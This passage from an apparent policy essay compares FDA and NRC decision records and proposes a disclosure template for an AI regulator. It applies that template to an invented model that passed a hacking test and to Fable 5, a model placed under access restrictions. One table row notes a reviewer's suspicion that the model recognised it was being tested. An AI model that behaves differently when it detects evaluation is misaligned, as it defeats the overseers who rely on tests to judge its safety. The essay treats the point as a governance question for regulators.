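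The NRC publishes a safety evaluation report. For each part of the design, the agency's staff describe what the company claimed, which rule applied, how they checked the claim and what they concluded. Most of the staff's questions and the company's answers go into an online public library.

| | FDA | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| Main record | Reviews by doctors, statisticians and other specialists, with a summary | Safety evaluation report, arranged by subject |
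| Disagreement | The summary must cover critical disagreements | Staff can file a formal differing opinion and ask for its release |
| Unfinished business | Studies that the company must do after approval | Licence conditions, and issues that later applicants must resolve |
| What the agency removes | Trade secrets and patients' details | Trade secrets and security details |

A regulator can approve a design without claiming to know everything about it. When the NRC certified the NuScale reactor design in 2023, it left three issues open, including whether the steam generator's tubes would withstand certain swings in water flow. Anyone who wants to build the reactor has to resolve these issues first.

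For a long time, the FDA was much less open about refusals. In 2015, Peter Lurie and colleagues compared 61 of its refusal letters with the companies' press releases. The press releases contained only 14% of the letters' statements about what was wrong. Seven letters mentioned higher death rates among treated patients, but only one press release did. The FDA began publishing refusal letters in 2025, with trade secrets removed. An AI authority should publish its refusals from the start, because a developer can't be expected to describe its own failure fully.

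### A decision record for an AI model

The table below lists headings for a decision record, with entries for an invented model that passed a hacking test. The last column shows what the public could have filled in about Fable 5 after the ban ended.

| Heading | Invented model | Fable 5, from public sources |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and scope | Approved for one year, for the tested version on the developer's own servers | Licence required for foreign nationals' access from 12 to 30 June |
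| What the authority verified | Its staff ran 2,000 new attempts and none succeeded | CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, according to Anthropic |
| What it took on the developer's word | The training data contained none of the test questions | Weaker models could do the same; the new filter blocks over 99% of attempts |
| What nobody tested | Attacks that take longer than a day | Unknown |
| Estimated risk and limit | 1.9% chance that the model is unsafe; limit 3.8% | None published |
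| Who disagreed, and why | One reviewer thought the model had recognised the test | Anthropic, about how serious the problem was |
| What would reopen the decision | One confirmed success, an undisclosed test run, or further training | None published |
| What the authority withheld, and why | The test questions, because developers could train on them | The evidence and the standard |

The third heading is probably the most useful. A hospital thinking of buying the model can see which claims nobody has checked, and a researcher can choose one to investigate. The heading also discourages the authority from presenting the developer's claims as its own findings.

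The conditions for reopening the decision need to be specific enough that an outsider could tell when they are met. "One confirmed success at the hacking task" is a better condition than "significant new information", which would leave officials free to ignore bad news about a model they had approved. For each condition, the regulator should also record a deadline for the new review and whether the model stays on sale in the meantime.

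When the inputs are partly guesswork, publishing a range would be more honest than publishing a figure as precise as 1.9%, and the record should show how the authority reached it. It would take years to find out whether the estimates were accurate. If the authority approved 20 models a year, each with a 2% chance of being unsafe, it should expect only two unsafe ones in five years.
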